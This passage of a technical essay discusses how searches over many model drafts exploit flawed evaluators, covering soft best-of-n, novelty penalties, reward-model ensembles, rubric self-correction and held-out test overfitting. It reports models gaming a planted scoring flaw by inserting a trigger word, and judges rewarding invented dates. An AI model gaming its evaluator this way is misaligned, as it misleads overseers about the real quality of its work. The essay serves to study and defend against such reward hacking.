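3. Go through the drafts in turn. Reject any below the cutoff, and accept each of the others with probability (score − cutoff)/(highest possible score − cutoff).
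4. Return the first accepted draft. If there is none, return one more draft regardless of its score.

If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02, the cutoff is 0.8, so a draft scoring 0.9 has a 50% chance of acceptance. However large the batch is, no output becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in a single draft.

Sriraman and Block achieve the same kind of limit with a simpler rule, which draws N drafts and returns one at random from the top N/M. No output becomes more than about M times as likely as it would be from the generator alone. They derive the rule as a penalty for departing from the generator's usual outputs, but the rule doesn't measure how unusual a particular draft is. The table applies these rules to the one-in-100 example, assuming large batches and a judge whose score equals the draft's percentile.

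| Selection rule | Chance of returning an exploit | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-17 (the best n) | 16% | 1.36 |
| Best-of-100 | 63% | 0.28 |
| Huang and colleagues' rule, limit of 10 | 10% | 1.41 |
| Random pick from the top tenth | 10% | 1.52 |
| Random pick from the top hundredth | 100% | −1.00 |

As the last row shows, a rule returns only exploits if they fill the part of the ranking it draws from. Someone still has to choose M or β, and the best β depends on the evaluator's error, which a user rarely knows. Once the limit is set correctly, these rules do protect against drawing too many drafts.

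In Huang and colleagues' experiments with 8,192 drafts, best-of-n lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6 percent when the weak OASST evaluator was used, while their rule raised it by 0.9 percent. With better evaluators, the differences were mostly within the margin of error, and best-of-n sometimes did slightly better. The comparison also favours their rule, because they picked the best β for each case but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice where a user can tune n, which seems right.

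### Marking down unfamiliar outputs

Learned evaluators are least reliable on unfamiliar outputs, so Yu and colleagues lower the scores of such outputs with a method they call *caution*:

1. Take a frozen reward model and record the numbers that one of its inner layers computes for a response.
2. Train a small second network to predict those numbers, using the generator's ordinary answers to a set of training questions. Nobody has to label the answers right or wrong.
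3. During a search, measure the second network's prediction error on each draft. The error tends to be large for drafts unlike the training answers.
4. Subtract λ times the error from the draft's score, and return the draft with the highest result.

The second network learned only from answers to GSM8K questions. The table shows accuracy, in percent, with 512 drafts.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
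|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

Yu and colleagues report a 15.5 percent improvement on GSM8K, but they compare caution's peak accuracy, 82.6 percent, with best-of-n's accuracy at 512 drafts. When both use 512 drafts, the improvement is 13.4 percent. On the two harder sets, the best policy was to ignore the reward model and return the most familiar-looking draft.

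Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the penalty was high because the answer didn't follow the required format. They also found that a larger second network predicted the inner layer more accurately but gave worse results. They suspect it predicted unfamiliar responses too well to flag them.

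Caution relies on exploits looking unusual and good outputs looking ordinary. The firm wording in the history example appeared in a quarter of all drafts, so caution would not penalise it. AlphaEvolve's 112-point grid was valuable because nobody had produced one before, and a large penalty on novelty would hinder a search for such discoveries.

Disagreement among evaluators is an older warning sign of gaming. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. Suppose an exploit scores 9 with four of the models and 2 with the fifth, while an honest draft scores 7 with all five. The exploit wins 7.6 to 7 on the average, but loses 2 to 7 on the lowest score and 3.7 to 7 on the average minus half the variance.

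Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization with either of these cautious rules in searches of up to 12,500 drafts. Averaging the models' scores did lead to overoptimization when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. But a larger reward model both supplied the training labels and served as the measure of true quality, so any bias the five models learned from it would have counted as correct.

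Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, and made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 drafts, they disagreed more than half the time. Ensembles that mixed pretraining runs worked better than ensembles that shared one, which was the kind Coste and colleagues used.

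Even in the mixed ensembles, every member overrated some of the same bad outputs. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained summarisers against these ensembles, the summaries became too short if the goal was factual accuracy and too wordy if it was overall quality. An ensemble protects against errors that its members make separately. If each of five members has an independent 10 percent chance of overrating an exploit, all five overrate it once in 100,000 times, but if they share the flaw, they all do so once in ten. Later work, which *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews, reduced the computing that ensembles need by sharing most of the network between members or averaging their weights, but this probably doesn't make the members' errors more independent.

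*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) describes a method that scores each draft with a weighted sum of reward-model scores and the log-probabilities assigned by several language models. It then picks a draft at random, as soft best-of-n does. A high weight on the generator's own log-probability favours outputs that are likely under the generator. An algorithm sets the weights by maximising true quality on a small labelled set, and a weight can be negative. In a test on multiple-choice science questions, a simulated evaluator that was right less often than random guessing became useful with a negative weight, because a high score from it was evidence that an answer was wrong.

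In a second test, four small models scored each other's GSM8K answers, with weights learned from 200 labelled questions. The learned weights usually beat equal weights and improved more steadily with more drafts. When Gemma 3 1B wrote the answers, its own scores got a weight of almost zero, while those of Phi-3.5 Mini, by far the best of the four at maths, got 34. Much of the method's success here thus came from finding out which model to trust. A user who can run Phi-3.5 might as well have it write the answers, since it gets 81.5 percent right in single drafts, against Gemma's 43.7. When Phi-3.5 wrote them, every method gained only slightly. As with HedgeTune, the labelled questions must contain the flaws that will matter later.

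### Repairing the evaluator

The usual repair is to run the search, read the winners, fix the flaw they reveal and run the search again. Winners are much more informative than random drafts. In the one-in-100 example, the best of 100 drafts is an exploit whenever any of the 100 is, so reading that one winner reveals the flaw as often as reading all 100 would. (The reader does have to recognise the exploit.)

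Suppose an evaluator has three flaws of this kind, exploited by one draft in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Best-of-100 returns an exploit 67 percent of the time at first, 10 percent after someone fixes the most commonly exploited flaw and 1 percent after the next fix. Patching works this well only if the flaws are few and the patches add no new ones. Krcah's second measure of jumping and the yes-or-no rule for AlphaEvolve's oracle both introduced new problems, and repeated retraining did not stop searches from fooling the digit classifier.

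An exact check can rule out a whole class of flaws. The function cos(200πx) − 0.5 passed a test for nonnegativity at 101 evenly spaced points, although it is negative over most of the interval. Its slope never exceeds 200π, or about 628, and every point in the interval is within 0.005 of a checkpoint, so the function can fall at most π, or about 3.14, below its value at the nearest checkpoint. An evaluator that requires a value of at least π at every checkpoint will therefore never accept a function with this slope limit that goes negative. It rejects this function, which equals 0.5 at every checkpoint.

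Such a check also rejects some valid functions. A function that stays above 0.5 and has the same slope limit would pass only if the checkpoints were about 0.0015 apart and the threshold were lowered to match. The evaluator must also work out the slope limit itself instead of accepting the candidate's figure. As with proof checkers, the formal statement may also be wrong.

When the specification is a written rubric, a model may be able to help repair it. *Specification Self-Correction* (Gallego, 2025) tested a four-step procedure in which the model writes a response under a faulty rubric, explains how the response meets the rubric, rewrites the rubric with all of this in its context, and then writes a new response under the revised rubric. The revised rubric can be reused for later tasks of the same kind.

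The planted flaw was fake scoring code that appeared to give full marks to any text containing an arbitrary word, such as "exorbitant". Five models used the word in 59 percent of their first responses on average, and in 3.2 percent after rewriting the rubric. Telling them not to game the rubric only lowered the rate to about 42 percent. The marks another model gave for writing quality rose or stayed the same. In a coding test with two agents and eight tasks each, a similar planted flaw affected 69 percent of first attempts and no attempts after the rewrite.

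The method would probably do less well against an ordinary flaw, and Gallego acknowledges that real flaws are often subtler. The fake code carried a note saying that it was internal and not for release, and the rewriting prompt asked for a rubric to use with other models. A model could have dropped the code because of the note, without recognizing it as a flaw. Gallego also didn't test rewriting the rubric without gaming it first, so we can't tell whether the gamed response helped. If a separate reward model or test suite does the scoring, improving the rubric in the generator's prompt doesn't change that evaluator.

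### Checking the winners independently

In the essay study, a judge that shared the author's context gave inflated marks. The judge can start each round in a new context that contains only the task, the rubric and the current text. This costs nothing extra, and the author can still receive the judge's comments. A new context doesn't remove blind spots that the author and judge share, and using a different model as the judge is a better way to address those.

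Scoring the winner again corrects for luck. In the earlier example, where half of the variance in scores was noise, the best of 100 drafts scored 3.55 on average but had a true quality of 1.77. A second score with independent error would also average 1.77. Someone who scores a sample of drafts twice can estimate the correction in advance. The correlation between the two scores is the share of the variance that isn't noise. Here it is one half, so the winner's lead over the average draft should shrink by half.

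Rescoring doesn't correct errors the scorer makes every time, such as rewarding invented citations. Detecting those errors requires a different kind of check, such as the held-out tests that revealed the compiler's stored answers. But a held-out test stays reliable only as long as the search doesn't use its results.

### Why a held-out test wears out

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem in machine-learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit answers and see how well they match a hidden set of labels. If an entrant fixes k submissions in advance and there are n labels, the chance that any score differs from the submission's true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2k × e^(−2ε²n). With 4,000 labels, a single score is within 2.1 percentage points of the true accuracy with 95 percent confidence. For 1,000 scores at once, the margin is 3.6 points. Testing many candidates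 therefore adds little error, provided that nobody uses the results to design new ones.

Scores become much less reliable when entrants can use feedback from earlier submissions. Blum and Hardt describe an entrant who submits random yes-or-no answers, keeps the lists that score above 50 percent, and combines them by majority vote. Each list kept matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these advantages. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 random lists, the combined list should score about 61 percent, although it is no better than a coin toss on new questions. With k submissions and n labels, the gap between the score and true accuracy grows with √(k/n), far faster than for submissions fixed in advance.

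A revision loop can do the same thing without anyone intending it. It tries changes, keeps those that happen to raise the held-out score, and builds on them. This also made Hu and Tang's loops appear more accurate than they were.

Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman and colleagues analysed the general problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). According to Blum and Hardt, one of their methods keeps the error to around √(r × ln k/n), where k is the number of submissions, n is the number of test labels and r is the number of rounds in which results influence later choices. Ignoring constants, 1,000 submissions against 4,000 labels give an error of about 4 percentage points with one round of feedback and 42 with a hundred. A team's test therefore stays much more reliable if it scores 1,000 candidates in one batch than if it scores ten, adjusts its system and repeats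 this a hundred times.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives entrants less information about their scores. It stores an entrant's best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it republishes the old one. With a margin of one percentage point, the published score can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions there are. Entrants learn from most submissions only that they didn't beat their previous best by more than the margin.

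Blum and Hardt proved that the error of the Ladder's published best score is at most proportional to the cube root of ln(kn)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test labels. This is a great improvement when there are many submissions, but the guarantee is weak for small tests. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, the bound is more than 20 points, whatever the margin. The Ladder did much better in simulations, where even a majority-vote attack adapted to it caused only a small bias.

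A held-out test can stay reliable through many submissions. When Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to re-score 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a real competition, the ranking was almost the same as the original, because the entrants had hardly overfitted. But *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) proves that the number of labels sufficient for a given accuracy under the Ladder grows in proportion to the number of accounts. By that bound, ten separate searches sharing one test would need about ten times as many test cases as a single search.

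### Choosing n for a small task

Suppose an archive wants one-paragraph summaries of 2,000 local-history documents. One model writes drafts and another scores them from 1 to 10. An archivist can read only several hundred summaries.

For each of 100 documents, the archive generates 64 drafts, and the judge marks each in a fresh context. The archivist then reads the first draft and the highest-marked of the first 4, of the first 16 and of all 64, without knowing which is which. The same draft often fills more than one of these four places, so the archivist reads about 325 drafts instead of 400. The results (invented for this example) are as follows.

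| Drafts (n) | Judge's average mark | Acceptable winners | Winners with an invented date | Winners with other faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 71 | 0 | 29 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 82 | 1 | 17 |
| 16 | 8.5 | 84 | 5 | 11 |
| 64 | 8.9 | 76 | 17 | 7 |

The judge seems to favor precise dates, even false ones. The pattern fits an exploit that appears in about three drafts in 1,000 and is always picked when it does, which explains why the archivist saw none among the single drafts. If the archive could do nothing about this flaw, it should choose n = 4. An invented date does more harm in an archive than a clumsy sentence, the difference between 82 and 84 could easily be chance, and four drafts take a quarter of the compute of sixteen.

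But a short program can check for this flaw almost exactly by rejecting any draft that mentions a year not found in the document, though it also rejects a few drafts that worked out a year correctly. The archive applies the check to the drafts it already has, and the archivist reads the new winners, at most 23 of them. Now 88 winners are acceptable at n = 16 and 91 at n = 64. The archive chooses 16, because three more acceptable winners don't justify generating four times as many drafts.

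The figure of 88 is probably a little high, because the archive also used those documents to help choose the check and n. It therefore runs the finished system once on 100 new documents. The archivist accepts 86 of the summaries, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 78 to 91 percent for the acceptance rate. None of the 100 summaries contains a new exploit, but a sample of that size only makes it unlikely that one affects more than 3 percent of winners, or 60 of the 2,000 summaries.

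The archivist therefore keeps reading one summary in twenty as the system produces them. A sample of 100 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one case of any fault that affects 3 percent of summaries. If the archive changes the judge based on these findings, it needs new documents to measure accuracy again.
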